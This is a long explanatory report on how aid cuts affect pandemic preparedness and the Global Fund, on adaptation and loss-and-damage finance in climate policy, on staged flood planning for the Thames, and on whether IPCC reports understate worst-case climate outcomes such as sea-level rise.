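The Pandemic Fund and the Global Fund, which finances work on malaria, HIV and tuberculosis, were both short of money because the same governments were cutting aid overall. If donors had been moving money from the three diseases to preparedness, the Pandemic Fund should have grown as the Global Fund shrank. Instead, the Independent Panel doubted that the Pandemic Fund could survive if the United States' pledges, two-thirds of the total, did not arrive.

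The best-known estimate of the human toll is a projection by Cavalcanti and colleagues, published in *The Lancet* in 2025. They calculated that the USAID cuts could cause more than 14 million additional deaths by 2030, with a range of 8.5 million to 19.7 million. They estimated how death rates in poorer countries had varied with USAID funding over two decades, then simulated the effect of losing most of it. The projection covers all causes of death, not only the three diseases. It will be too high if the lasting cuts are smaller than they assumed or if other funders fill the gap.

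The results observed so far are less dire. *Despite Funding Cuts, Global Fund Sustains Progress Against HIV, TB And Malaria* (Cullinan, 2026) reports from the fund's September results that 26.9 million people in the countries it supports were on HIV treatment in 2025, up from 25.6 million a year earlier. Programmes treated 7.4 million people for tuberculosis and handed out 196 million mosquito nets, 34 million more than in 2024.

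Those figures rule out a general collapse of treatment in 2025, but they measure services rather than deaths. Countries usually distribute nets in large campaigns every few years, so one year's increase may reflect the timing of a campaign. The fund was still spending money that donors had pledged in 2022. Its director, Peter Sands, said that some countries had coped with remarkably little damage while others "were much harder hit", and that HIV prevention had suffered badly. People who contract HIV because of those cuts may not become ill for years, so one year of results cannot show whether a projection to 2030 is right.

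Some governments replaced part of the lost aid. In low-income countries, government health spending per person grew by an average of 8% a year between 2024 and 2026, according to Think Global Health, but total spending per person still fell by 3% a year.

### Clinics and laboratories with two uses

One way to avoid choosing between the two budgets is to pay for things that serve both purposes. In *An "Always On" Approach to Health Care and Public Health Systems*, Seidman, Akodu and colleagues propose that the clinics, laboratories and staff that treat ordinary disease should also detect and respond to outbreaks. A nurse who gives adults flu vaccines every winter can give a pandemic vaccine when one arrives. A laboratory that tests for tuberculosis every day already has trained staff and working machines when a new virus appears.

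Suppose a laboratory costs $10 million a year and its routine tests are worth $8 million. Its value in a pandemic then has to average only $2 million a year to justify the cost, compared with $10 million for a laboratory used only during outbreaks. A health ministry can therefore approve the first laboratory without relying heavily on estimates of pandemic risk. It can also show voters the benefits of routine testing every year, which should make the budget harder to cut.

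During the Ebola outbreak that began in 2018, for example, the Democratic Republic of Congo built laboratories that could read the genes of viruses, and it kept them running afterwards. In March 2020, two weeks after reporting its first COVID-19 case, it became one of the first countries to put the virus's genetic data in a public database. It later helped neighbouring countries track COVID-19 and used the same capacity for malaria, mpox and polio. Guinea and Nigeria similarly used their tuberculosis testing machines to test for COVID-19. But each machine can run only a limited number of tests a day, so tuberculosis patients are harmed unless there is spare capacity.

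Congo's experience in 2026 also shows the limits of the approach. *‘We Live With Fear’* (Maxmen, 2026) reports that when Ebola broke out again, health workers lacked tests and protective gear because travel bans and fighting had disrupted supplies. There was also no effective vaccine. The opinion article *Trump Gutted USAID. Congo Pays the Price in an Ebola Epidemic* (Gambino and Nabunya, 2026) blames the lack of a vaccine, weak health care, conflict and aid cuts together, and nobody has separated their effects. The OECD projected that health aid would fall by 46.6% in Congo and 53.5% in Uganda, which also had cases.

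Ordinary clinics have little reason to stockpile protective suits for Ebola or develop a vaccine against a rare virus. They also can't supply the $50–100 billion in emergency finance that the Independent Panel thinks a pandemic would require. WHO's emergency fund paid out $55.5 million in 2024 and took in $22 million. Some detection systems are also too expensive to justify by routine care. Seidman and colleagues cite a proposal for American emergency departments to read all the genetic material in samples from patients with flu-like illness. If the system covered 30% of the population, it would have a 95% chance of detecting a virus like the one that causes COVID-19 after about ten patients had come in. It would cost $400–800 million a year.

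Seidman and colleagues acknowledge that the political argument for their approach is still a hypothesis. Nobody has tested whether governments protect dual-use systems better than single-purpose ones when budgets shrink.

### Pathogens in exchange for medicines

A government also has to decide whether to share the information its laboratories produce. In 2006, during an outbreak of H5N1 bird flu, Indonesia withheld information about the virus because companies could use it to develop vaccines without Indonesia's consent or any assurance that Indonesians would get them. Sharing can also harm a country, as when other countries closed their borders to South Africa after it reported the Omicron variant of COVID-19.

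The WHO Pandemic Agreement is meant to make this a fair exchange. WHO's member states adopted the main text in May 2025, but countries cannot join until they agree on an annex about access to pathogens and the sharing of benefits. Under the annex, governments would quickly share samples and genetic data from dangerous pathogens. In return, under the main text, participating manufacturers should make 20% of their pandemic vaccines, tests and treatments available to WHO, at least half of that as donations. Negotiators missed their first deadline, in May 2026. They now aim to have the annex ready for the World Health Assembly in May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026). Sixty countries must then ratify the agreement before it takes effect.

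Poorer countries insist on the link because rich countries bought most of the early COVID-19 vaccines. A government that loses thousands of children to malaria every year has little reason to assign scarce staff to watch for new viruses if other people get the resulting medicines first. The United Nations' *PPPR Political Declaration Final Text for Silence Procedure* (2026), a draft declaration on pandemics, expressed deep concern about unequal access to COVID-19 products. African and Caribbean countries strongly supported the declaration, while the European Union insisted that any sharing of technology by companies be voluntary and on agreed terms (Fletcher (2026), in *UN Declaration On Pandemic Readiness Appears Headed For General Assembly Approval*). The EU worries that weaker patents would discourage companies from developing the next vaccine.

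The UN General Assembly adopted a political declaration on pandemic preparedness in October 2026 by 153 votes to 3, with the United States, Israel and Argentina voting against (Cullinan, 2026, *With Only Three 'No' Votes, UN Adopts Political Declaration On Pandemic Preparedness*). The declaration cites a $15 billion annual gap in preparedness funding, but an alliance of campaign groups complained that it contains few measurable commitments or deadlines.

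The United States is negotiating health agreements with individual countries in sub-Saharan Africa that make aid conditional on sharing pathogens, according to Think Global Health's *One Year Post USAID, Global Health Funding Stuck in Limbo*. In the first agreements, it pledged only half of what the same countries received in 2024, and Kenya's agreement has already been suspended over concerns about data privacy. A country that declines to share pathogens for American pandemic preparedness therefore risks losing aid for diseases that are killing its people now.

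## How did climate policy come to pay for adaptation as well as emission cuts?

Governments began paying for adaptation, such as sea walls and drought-resistant crops, after poorer countries had demanded help for years and it had become clear that emission cuts would come too late to prevent much of the damage. Many environmentalists once opposed even talking about adaptation because they feared voters would see less reason to cut emissions. Experiments have since found little sign of that effect.

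### The taboo

In the 1980s officials discussed adaptation as an ordinary option. By 1992 Al Gore, soon to be US vice-president, was calling faith in it "a kind of laziness". The underlying worry was that people take more risks when something protects them from the consequences, which economists call moral hazard. In *Al Gore Comes Around on Adaptation*, Pielke quotes *The Economist*'s summary of the environmentalists' view, which was that adapting was like putting out a fire on the Titanic: desirable, but less important than changing course.

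The UN climate convention of 1992 also made adaptation harder to fund. It defines climate change as only the change that human activity causes by altering the atmosphere. Pielke (2005) argued in *Misdefining "climate change"* that this definition created a bias against adaptation. A village on a flood plain needs the same embankment whether or not emissions have made the floods worse. Under the convention's definition, though, only the flooding added by emissions is a climate problem, so a donor can ask the village to show how much of its flood risk comes from emissions.

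In 2007 Pielke, Prins and colleagues, in *Lifting the taboo on adaptation*, gave three reasons to drop the objection to adaptation. Past emissions had already made some warming unavoidable. The countries that would suffer most were asking for protection. And vulnerability was rising for reasons unrelated to greenhouse gases, such as the growth of coastal cities. In the Philippines, for example, the sea was rising by 1 to 3 millimetres a year, while pumping out groundwater lowered the land by several centimetres a year. For every dollar that warming would add to tropical cyclone damage by 2050, Pielke and colleagues expected population growth and rising wealth to add $22 to $60.

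The cyclone figures are a good argument for stronger buildings. They give little reason to neglect emissions, because they cover a single hazard and stop in 2050, before much of the warming that emission cuts could prevent. Gore eventually told *The Economist* that he had been wrong to think adaptation took effort away from prevention, and that poor countries needed help.

Those countries had been asking for help since before the convention existed. In 1991 Vanuatu, on behalf of a group of small island states, proposed an insurance pool funded by industrial countries to compensate low-lying countries for sea-level rise. Governments did not adopt the proposal. The convention committed rich countries to helping particularly vulnerable ones with the costs of adaptation, but it set no amount.

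### Dividing the money

In 2001 governments agreed to create the Adaptation Fund under the Kyoto Protocol, the treaty that set emission targets for rich countries. The fund received 2% of the carbon credits that projects in developing countries earned by cutting emissions. Selling these credits gave it an income that did not depend on donors' yearly budgets. But the price of credits collapsed in the early 2010s, and the fund has relied mainly on donations since.

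The Green Climate Fund, which governments set up in 2010, aims to split its money evenly between mitigation and adaptation over time. It measures the split in grant equivalents, which count only the part of its support that amounts to a gift. If the terms of a $100 million loan for a solar farm are generous enough to be worth $30 million to the borrower, the loan counts the same as a $30 million grant for a sea wall. The method suits adaptation because a sea wall, unlike a solar farm, usually earns no money to repay a loan. It also means that an even split can send far more cash to mitigation.

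The even split protects adaptation's share of the fund, but not the fund's size. The Green Climate Fund announced record financing in October (*GCF financing tops USD 3 billion for consecutive record year*, 2026), the same year Britain halved its pledge.

The Paris Agreement of 2015 applies a looser version of the rule to all climate finance, which "should aim to achieve a balance" between adaptation and emission cuts. It sets no ratio, and emission cuts still receive more money. In 2023 developed countries' adaptation finance fell even though their total climate finance rose, according to Carbon Brief's *UN report*. Governments promised in 2021 to double adaptation finance from its 2019 level by 2025, and in 2025 they called for it to triple by 2035.

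The latest *Adaptation Gap Report* from the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) compares these sums with what developing countries need. The figures come from Global Issues' *'The world is not ready'* (2026).

| Adaptation in developing countries | US dollars per year |
|---|---|
| International public finance, 2024 | 28.2–31.7 billion |
| Doubling target for 2025 | 40 billion |
| Projected finance in 2035 if it triples | 85–120 billion |
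| Estimated need by 2035 | 305 billion |

After inflation, even the tripled sum would cover 20–29% of the need. Finance grew by just $1 billion in 2024, and at that pace it would reach about $43 billion at most by 2035. The estimate of need is a projection that leaves out private companies' own costs, which could double it. The comparison also omits what developing countries spend from their own budgets, so donors would not have to fill the whole gap. But estimated need is ten times current finance, and no plausible correction would close that gap.

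### Paying for losses

Some damage happens despite emission cuts and adaptation. Climate negotiators call it loss and damage, and rich countries long resisted paying for it because they feared that payment would imply legal liability. When governments adopted the Paris Agreement, they recognised loss and damage but stated that this recognition gave no basis for liability or compensation. In 2022, they agreed to create a fund for it.

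The loss and damage fund had received 176 requests from 119 countries by November 2026, for a total of about $2.8 billion, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *COP31 reaches agreement on 36 issues despite final pact deadlock*. It had set aside $342 million for them, enough for about 21 requests at the average of $16 million. *Loss & Damage Fund* (Palmuu 2026), an account from the advocacy group Third World Network, reports that donors had yet to deliver about $325 million they had pledged. The fund's board approved none of the requests in July, which ActionAid USA's *Starved for resources* attributes to the shortage of money.

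On 26 August 2026 an avalanche of ice and rock sent floods through central Nepal that killed more than 1,400 people and left over 5,000 missing. In October the board of the UN climate disaster fund earmarked $20 million for Nepal, the most a country can request in one application. The New Indian Express' *UN climate disaster fund moves to provide $20 million aid for Nepal* (2026) reports that this was the first money the fund had set aside for any country, that Nepal still had to submit a full proposal, and that the fund had not yet paid anything out. Nepal's government puts the cost of reconstruction at $4.78 billion. The $822 million that donors had pledged for all countries would cover only about 17% of that.

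The European Union's board member said the decision set no precedent. Pakistan's member objected, because a country planning for disasters needs to know whether help will come next time. The Marshall Islands' nuclear tribunal had clear rules for awards but too little money to pay them. The loss and damage fund so far lacks both long-term rules and enough money.

### What the November 2026 conference decided

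The yearly UN climate conference, COP31, ended in Antalya, Turkey, on 22 November without an overall agreement. The EU, Britain and several climate-vulnerable countries rejected the proposed "Antalya pact", which made no clear reference to curbing fossil fuels. Governments also failed to decide on a proposed $120 billion target for adaptation, according to Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026). Bittle (2026) reports in *Nepal hoped for flood aid at COP31. It got nothing* that Nepal left without aid.

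They did adopt narrower decisions. The Adaptation Fund will now serve only the Paris Agreement, whose new carbon market gives the fund 5% of certain credits, compared with 2% under the Kyoto Protocol. A task force will improve indicators for measuring progress on adaptation, and a work programme on climate finance will run through 2027 and 2028.

In another Third World Network account, *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, Chatterjee and Kung (2026) report that many developing countries would have accepted the pact despite its weak promises on adaptation money. They blame the EU for insisting on language about fossil fuels. The EU replied that it could not sign a text that weakened earlier commitments on the cause of the warming. Because negotiators had put emissions and adaptation in one package, the dispute over emissions also blocked the adaptation measures.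 It is unclear how much vulnerable countries lost, since Carbon Brief describes the rejected text as vague on finance too.

### Does learning about adaptation weaken support for emission cuts?

Surveys show that people who support mitigation tend to support adaptation too. Brügger, Morton and Dessai found a strong association in two European samples in 2015. This could be because people who worry about the climate support any remedy, so only an experiment can show whether hearing about adaptation changes people's minds.

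In a British experiment published in 2016, Howell, Capstick and Whitmarsh randomly assigned 800 people to read one of four texts, which described either adaptation or mitigation, and either personal or government action. Overall, attitudes to emission cuts did not differ detectably between those who read about adaptation and those who read about mitigation. Carrico and colleagues found no loss of support for emission cuts in American experiments in 2015, nor did Urban and colleagues in a four-country test in 2021.

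In a 2014 study, Evans, Milfont and Lawrence found that people who considered how their own area would have to adapt became more willing to cut emissions. Campaigners had feared they would become less willing. One likely reason for the result is that planning for local flooding makes climate change seem closer and more serious.

The experiments cannot rule out a small loss of support. A study with 400 people reading each kind of text, like the British one, has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.2 standard deviations. For a policy that half the public supports, that is about ten percentage points. Such a study could easily miss a true fall of three points, which could decide a close vote.

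Some other remedies do reduce support. Hagmann, Ho and Loewenstein reported in 2019 that fewer people supported a carbon tax when they could also choose a cheap "nudge", such as enrolling households in green electricity by default. The effect disappeared when participants learned how little the nudge would achieve and that the tax would cost less than they assumed. This suggests that a remedy reduces support when it is presented as an easy substitute. A sea wall is expensive and protects one stretch of coast, so people may be less likely to mistake it for a solution to climate change.

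These experiments address the fear about public opinion fairly well, but none of them tested politicians or lobbyists. A government can cite adaptation as an excuse to delay emission cuts even if hearing about adaptation doesn't change voters' opinions, and a minister with a fixed budget may still have to cut spending on one to pay for the other.

### The dispute over Gates's memo

In October 2025, two weeks before that year's climate conference, Bill Gates published a memo called *Three Tough Truths About Climate*. Gates funds both malaria programmes and clean-energy companies. He wrote that climate change would have serious consequences but would not end civilisation, and that a "doomsday" outlook led people to focus too much on near-term emission targets. He wanted governments to judge climate spending by its effect on human welfare, especially health and farming in the poorest countries.

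Gates's main evidence came from the University of Chicago's Climate Impact Lab, which found that projected deaths from climate change fall by more than half when researchers account for economic growth in poor countries. Richer people can afford cooling, clinics and sturdier houses, so development is a form of adaptation, much as Pielke and colleagues had argued in 2007. Gates still supported cutting emissions to zero, and wrote that every tenth of a degree of avoided warming was valuable. But he told reporters that he would accept a tenth of a degree more warming in exchange for eradicating malaria.

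Michael Mann, a climate scientist, replied that Gates had the problem backwards because the climate crisis is the greatest threat to developing countries. Kristie Ebi, who studies climate and health, agreed that the UN talks should focus on well-being, but said Gates assumed that clean technology would spread faster while nothing else changed. The climate scientist Michael Oppenheimer warned that opponents of climate policy would misuse the memo. President Trump promptly declared that Gates had admitted being wrong about climate change, which Gates called a gigantic misreading. People once feared that talk of adaptation would be misused in this way, though this one episode doesn't show that the misuse changed any policy.

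Gates's choice between malaria and a tenth of a degree is closer than it sounds. The economist Daniel Bressler estimated in 2021 that every 4,434 tonnes of carbon dioxide emitted in 2020 would cause one extra death by 2100 if the world warmed by about 4°C. A tenth of a degree corresponds to roughly 220 billion tonnes, or about five years of global emissions. At Bressler's rate, that would cause 50 million deaths over 80 years, or about 620,000 a year, which is roughly malaria's current toll. With warming of 2.4°C, closer to what forecasters now expect, his rate is less than half as high, which would favour eradicating malaria. His uncertainty range includes zero extra deaths, since milder winters save lives, but his estimate leaves out deaths from floods, crop failure and war.

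No one can redirect most clean energy spending to mosquito nets, because it comes from companies and households that want electricity. Foreign aid does involve this trade-off, since a donor can spend the same dollar on a wind farm in a middle-income country or on vaccines in a poor one. Gates's argument is strongest for foreign aid, particularly after the aid cuts of 2025.

It is weaker as a guide to global emission targets. Gates relied on projected warming of 2–3°C by 2100, and economic growth protects people less reliably if warming is much worse than that or disrupts growth. Health spending does little to reduce the chance of either. Chris Field, another climate scientist, said in reply to the memo that the world should invest in both climate action and human development.

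### Building in stages on the Thames

Adaptation has its own tail risk, because a wall built for the likely sea level may fail if the sea rises much further. London's flood planners dealt with this by deciding in stages. Their plan, the Environment Agency's Thames Estuary 2100, was published in 2012 and covers the tidal river and its defences, including the Thames Barrier, a row of movable gates in use since 1982. These defences protect about 1.4 million people and £320 billion of property.

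The planners prepared for about 90 centimetres of sea-level rise by 2100 and tested their options against an extreme case of 2.7 metres. For a smaller rise, the agency could raise the river walls and modify the existing barrier. For a larger one, it could build a new barrier further downstream, or a permanent barrage with locks for ships. The plan starts with repairs and improvements that are worthwhile in almost any case and keeps land free for the larger works.

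Suppose a barrage would cost £10 billion and has a 20% chance of being needed in 40 years. Discounted at 3% a year, the expected cost of waiting and building it only if needed is about £0.6 billion, so waiting saves about £9.4 billion minus the cost of reserving the land. But waiting is safe only if the agency can finish the barrage in time. If delay added a 3% chance of a flood causing damage worth £320 billion in today's money, the expected loss would cancel the saving.

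The plan therefore has to specify when to begin the next step. The agency tracks ten indicators, including sea level, storm surges, river flow and the condition of the defences, and reviews the plan regularly. It works backwards from the level at which a defence would no longer be adequate. If a wall can withstand another metre of sea-level rise and its replacement takes 20 years to plan and build, work has to start 20 years before the sea has risen that metre. The agency therefore has to track the speed of the rise as well as the level. At 8 millimetres a year, the sea rises 16 centimetres in 20 years, so work has to start when it has risen 84 centimetres. At 20 millimetres a year, it rises 40 centimetres in that time, so work has to start at 60.

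A trigger can also give a false alarm. The agency wants to keep barrier closures to about 50 a year, because frequent use wears out the gates and leaves less time for maintenance. It closed the barrier 50 times in the winter of 2013–14, mostly because heavy rain had swollen the river. One stormy winter does not show that the sea is rising faster, so planners need several years of data and must include those years in the lead time.

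*The use of decision making under deep uncertainty in the IPCC* (2024) describes the general approach as looking for policies that work tolerably across many possible futures, instead of the best policy for a single forecast. The Dutch government uses a version for flooding and water supply, and regional planners in New Zealand use one for river floods. Officials can use the approach without agreeing on the probability of the extreme case, as long as they agree on what to measure and what they will do when those measurements change.

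London's flood defence schedule has already changed once, when a 2023 review moved the deadline for raising the walls upstream of the Thames Barrier from 2065 to 2050. The Environment Agency plans to choose the barrier's long-term replacement or upgrade by 2040 and have it working by 2070. That decision will be harder, because ministers will have to commit billions of pounds to protect against a flood that may still be decades away. Even a well-chosen trigger for starting work would come too late if Antarctic ice collapsed fast enough to raise the sea by a metre in less time than it takes to build a barrier.

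## Have IPCC reports understated the worst climate outcomes?

In 2007, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate science for governments, understated the worst case for sea-level rise. Its range for the rise by the end of the century, the best-known scientific range at the time, stopped at 59 centimetres, while London's planners tested their flood defences against a rise of 2.7 metres. The IPCC had left out the fastest kind of ice loss because it did not know how to calculate it. It disclosed the omission, but many readers took the range as a forecast of the whole rise. The evidence that the IPCC generally understates the worst outcomes is weaker, and some of it points the other way.

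### How outcomes drop out of a report

The IPCC does no research of its own. Every five to eight years, hundreds of scientists review the published literature and write three volumes, on physical science, on impacts and adaptation, and on cutting emissions. They can't review research on outcomes nobody has studied, and papers that appear after the deadline have to wait for the next report. The models behind the literature also have gaps. *Earth system high-impact events, tipping points and their consequences* (2026), the record of a workshop that the IPCC ran with the World Climate Research Programme, reports that current models of the whole Earth system omit or simplify how ice sheets interact with the ocean, the spread of forest fires and the sudden thaw of frozen ground.

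The authors also have to state how sure they are, and they use fixed terms for probability.

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

When IPCC authors can't estimate a probability, they can report only their confidence in a finding, from very low to very high, based on how much evidence there is and how well it agrees. A catastrophe with poorly understood causes therefore tends to get "low confidence", which a hurried reader can mistake for "unlikely". Ranges can mislead too. A "likely" range has at least a 66% chance of containing the true value, which leaves up to a one-in-three chance that the value falls outside it. A planner who builds a sea wall to the top of a likely range may be accepting about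 a one-in-six chance that the sea will rise further.

In the last step, government delegates approve each volume's short summary for policymakers line by line, by consensus. The authors can refuse a change that contradicts the underlying chapters. But one delegation can hold up a sentence, and sentences with neither a number nor a probability are harder for the authors to defend. Delegates can also press for stronger wording, so this step doesn't always make the summary milder.

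### The ice missing from the 2007 range

Ice sheets lose ice when their surface melts and when their glaciers slide faster into the sea. In 2007 scientists could calculate surface melting reasonably well, but not changes in ice flow. Observations had recently shown parts of the West Antarctic ice sheet changing much faster than models had simulated. If that ice sheet disintegrated, sea level could rise by 3 to 6 metres over a few centuries to a few millennia.

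*Climate change prediction*, by Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues, describes four options the IPCC had for projecting sea-level rise. It could use the existing ice models and attach warnings, give several rough estimates and discuss how far to trust each, call its numbers a probable lower bound, or add up everything it could calculate and assume that ice flow would stay roughly as it was. It chose the last option, which gave a range of 18 to 59 centimetres. Calling that range a lower bound would have required no new science and would have let readers know that the sea could well rise further.

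James Hansen, a NASA climate scientist, objected within weeks. *Scientific reticence and sea level rise* (Hansen, 2007) pointed out that the IPCC had given precise figures for part of the problem and none for the part that mattered most. The upper figure was also lower than the 88 centimetres in the IPCC's 2001 report, so journalists reported that the forecast had improved. Richard Alley, an IPCC author, defended the choice: "we don't know enough to give an answer".

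Hansen blamed what he called scientific reticence, a reluctance to state alarming conclusions in public. A lawyer in a court case had asked him to name one glaciologist who publicly agreed that the sea was likely to rise by more than a metre this century if emissions kept growing. He couldn't, although specialists had privately told him they were very worried. He thought scientists were rewarded for caution. In 1978 the glaciologist John Mercer had warned that West Antarctica's ice could disintegrate, and Hansen noticed that the scientists who called Mercer alarmist were seen as more authoritative. After Hansen published his own warning about fossil fuels in 1981, the US Department of Energy reversed a decision to fund his group.

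These are Hansen's own recollections, and he admitted that he could not prove that reticence existed. He thought the IPCC's caution made its conclusions widely accepted, so he did not ask it to change. He wanted the US National Academy of Sciences to publish a separate, plainly written report on the danger from ice sheets.

Hansen's own estimate shows why the IPCC hesitated. He assumed that the ice sheets would add 1 centimetre to sea level between 2005 and 2015, and that this amount would double every decade. The total would reach 5.1 metres by 2095, with half of it added in the last ten years. If the doubling took twenty years, the total would be only 52 centimetres. A few years of satellite data were not enough to show which doubling time was right. Hansen's figure for the first decade was about right, but satellites have recorded nothing close to a doubling since.

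### What later reports did about sea level

Each range in the table covers all the emissions scenarios in its report. The ranges start from slightly different base years, so small differences between them mean little.

| Report | Range for about 2100 | Treatment of rapid ice loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 9–88 cm | Left out uncertainty about ice flow in West Antarctica |
| 2007 | 18–59 cm | Assumed that ice flow would stay roughly constant |
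| 2013 | 28–98 cm | Included some; said a collapse in Antarctica could add several tenths of a metre |
| 2021 | 28–101 cm | Included what models could project; described a much worse case separately |

In 2021 the IPCC wrote that a sea level rise approaching 2 metres by 2100, and 5 metres by 2150, could not be ruled out if emissions were very high. It had low confidence in those figures, which were above its likely range. It said this could happen if the floating shelves that hold back Antarctica's glaciers broke up earlier than expected, the ice behind them retreated faster and faster, and Greenland lost more ice than models project.

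This was an improvement on 2007, because the summary that ministers read now gave a number and a cause for the worst case. The likely range still ended at about a metre, so an engineer who used only that range in a design would have missed the 2-metre case.

### Do climate scientists lean towards caution in general?

In 2013, Brysse and colleagues looked for a wider pattern in several reviews that had compared IPCC projections with later measurements. In 2001 the IPCC had projected that the sea would rise by less than 2 millimetres a year, but it rose by 3.3 millimetres a year between 1993 and 2006. Arctic summer sea ice shrank faster than any of the models in the 2007 report had simulated. None of the projections had included carbon from thawing permafrost (permanently frozen ground), which holds more than twice as much carbon as the atmosphere.

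Warming since 1990, by contrast, had stayed within the projected range, towards its upper end. The IPCC had made slightly stronger claims about hurricanes than a later panel of ten experts did. Its first report, in 1990, had projected more warming and sea-level rise than occurred. From this record, Brysse and colleagues concluded that the IPCC either got things about right or erred towards "least drama", and rarely exaggerated.

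There is less evidence than one might expect from the number of reviews, because several used much the same sea-level data and so aren't independent tests. The reviews also covered short periods and only a handful of variables. They mostly compared central projections with what happened, which reveals little about whether the reports understated the worst cases, since a central projection can be accurate even when the risk of extreme outcomes is underestimated. Törnqvist and colleagues illustrated part of this problem in 2025. In the mid-1990s the IPCC projected about 8 centimetres of sea-level rise over the next three decades, and the sea rose about 9. But it underestimated the ice sheets' contribution by around 2 centimetres, and ice sheets are the part that could produce a catastrophe.

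Brysse and colleagues trace the caution to the values of science. Scientists prize restraint, and most would rather miss a real effect than report a false one. This preference protects ordinary research from fads, but when lives depend on a warning, missing a real effect can do far more damage than a false alarm.

False alarms are also more embarrassing. In February 1992 NASA scientists found high levels of ozone-destroying chlorine over the Arctic and warned that an ozone hole might open that spring. The late winter was warmer than expected, and no hole appeared. Newspapers accused the agency of raising a false alarm, and a spokesman said it would not issue another press release until it had "a complete story to tell". The chemistry behind the warning was sound, and severe ozone loss occurred over the Arctic in 2011.

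Political attacks on climate scientists probably add to the pressure. Brysse and colleagues doubt that these attacks fully explain scientists' caution, because geologists were just as slow to accept that a meteorite had killed the dinosaurs, and no industry had a stake in that question. They suspect that groups are more cautious than individuals, since a committee can usually agree on the milder statement. Jonathan Shanklin, who helped discover the Antarctic ozone hole, told them that scientists' best guesses about climate change had often been worse than the figures in IPCC reports. The interviews make group caution a plausible explanation, but they don't show how large its effect is.

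However, a recent preprint by Galiani and colleagues found that in all six IPCC assessments, the summary for policymakers leaned further towards the severe end of the reported ranges than the technical summary did. The preprint, which Pielke describes in *Does the IPCC Exaggerate Climate Science?*, used three AI language models to compare matching claims in the two summaries. The difference was between 4% and 13% of the largest possible shift, and newspapers added another 5% to 9%. Pielke says this refutes the idea that climate scientists play down their findings.

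The comparison counts against the idea that line-by-line approval waters everything down, but it begins with the technical summary, so it can't detect outcomes that were already missing there. The shift was largest in the 2007 assessment, which omitted rapid ice loss, so a summary can stress the top of a range that is itself too low.

### The exchange over "Climate Endgame"

The dispute moved from sea level to the collapse of societies in 2022, when Kemp, Xu and colleagues argued in *Climate Endgame* that researchers had neglected the chance that climate change could kill a large part of humanity. They defined extreme climate change as warming of 3°C or more by 2100, and a global catastrophe as the death of a quarter of the world's people together with severe disruption to systems such as the food supply.

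Much of Kemp and colleagues' concern is about harms that set off other harms. If a cyclone knocks out the power, for example, a heatwave could then kill people who can't cool their homes. Harvest failures in several countries at once could push up food prices everywhere. They cite an estimate that the yearly chance of losing more than a tenth of production in the top four maize-growing regions rises from 7% at 2°C of warming to 86% at 4°C. Yet a review of 2,143 papers on climate and health found that only 189 had a dedicated discussion of more extreme effects or of risks such as famine and conflict. Kemp and colleagues asked the IPCC for a special report on catastrophic climate change because none of its fourteen special reports had covered the subject.

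Jehn, Schneider and colleagues counted how often IPCC reports mentioned each level of warming and compared the counts with the probability of each level. Their paper, *Betting on the best case*, found that the reports mentioned 1.5°C and 2°C far too often relative to their probability, and 3°C and above far too rarely. A follow-up, *Focus of the IPCC Assessment Reports Has Shifted to Lower Temperatures* (2022), found that the first four assessments mentioned warming above and below 2°C roughly equally, while the fifth and sixth concentrated on lower levels. In the sixth, only 14% of the temperatures mentioned were above 2°C. The special report on 1.5°C explains little of this, because excluding it lowers the share of mentions of 1.5°C only from 49% to 45%.

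Burgess, Pielke and Ritchie (2022), in *Catastrophic climate risks should be neither understated nor overstated*, instead counted mentions of scenarios, the sets of assumptions about future emissions that researchers feed into climate models. The highest ones, RCP8.5 and its successor SSP5-8.5, made up about half of all scenario mentions in the IPCC's last two volumes on impacts. Burgess, Pielke and Ritchie call both implausible. They also call SSP3-7.0 implausible, because it assumes a world in 2100 that still depends heavily on coal and has no climate policy. Kemp and colleagues had used that scenario for their maps of extreme heat.

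Burgess and colleagues consider SSP2-4.5 a more plausible high case. The IPCC associates it with 2.1 to 3.5°C of warming by 2100, and published estimates of the resulting economic damage run from about 2% to 15% of world output. They also warned that fear of catastrophe has done harm before. Exaggerated forecasts of overpopulation in the 1960s and 1970s contributed to forced sterilisation and to China's one-child policy.

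*Reply to Burgess et al* (Kemp, Xu and colleagues, 2022) argues that a scenario describes only what people emit. If forests and soils absorb less carbon than expected, or the climate is more sensitive to it, moderate emissions can lead to high temperatures. Moderate warming could also be catastrophic if societies are fragile. The reply divides the risk into five layers: emissions, the Earth's response, direct impacts, social fragility and the human reaction. If each layer has a 99% chance of going well, the chance that all five do is 0.99⁵, or about 95%, which leaves about a 5% chance of disaster.

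That 5% depends entirely on the assumed 99% and the assumption that one failed layer is enough to cause a disaster. If a disaster required at least two independent layers to fail, the chance would be about 0.1%. But as Kemp and colleagues acknowledge, the layers are not independent, since a hotter world also makes societies more fragile. The true figure could therefore be well above 0.1%, but it cannot be calculated from the example.

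### How both counts can be right

A researcher might run a crop model with RCP8.5 and report the harvest when the simulated world passes 2°C of warming. That paper would be classed as extreme in a count of scenarios but mild in a count of temperatures. References to the Paris Agreement's targets also add to the counts of "1.5°C" and "2°C", even in sentences about politics. So impact researchers can rely too heavily on an implausible emissions path while the reports contain little about life in a world 3°C warmer.

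Neither count measures research on catastrophes. A study of wheat yields in 2100 under RCP8.5 may not mention famine, war or the collapse of trade. Researchers may therefore overestimate ordinary damage by assuming too much coal use, and still neglect the chains of events that worry Kemp and colleagues. A government would want to correct both errors, because overestimating ordinary damage will make it misjudge how high to build sea walls this decade, and ignoring the chains of events may leave it with no plan for several harvests failing at once.

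For the seventh assessment, now under way, the scientists who design the standard scenarios dropped SSP5-8.5. They judged its emissions implausibly high because renewable energy has become cheap, many countries have climate policies, and recent emissions have not followed that path. In the new high scenario, governments weaken their present policies, and in a medium one they keep them. In some of the lower scenarios, the world exceeds its temperature target for a while and then removes carbon dioxide from the air.

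The new design also supports Kemp and colleagues' reply. In the main runs for the last assessment, modellers specified how much carbon dioxide the air would contain. In most of the new runs, they specify emissions, and the model calculates how much carbon the land and oceans absorb. A run with moderate emissions can then become unusually hot if the forests die back, provided the model represents forests well enough. Modellers can also extend the runs to 2500 to allow for the centuries that ice sheets and permafrost may take to respond fully.

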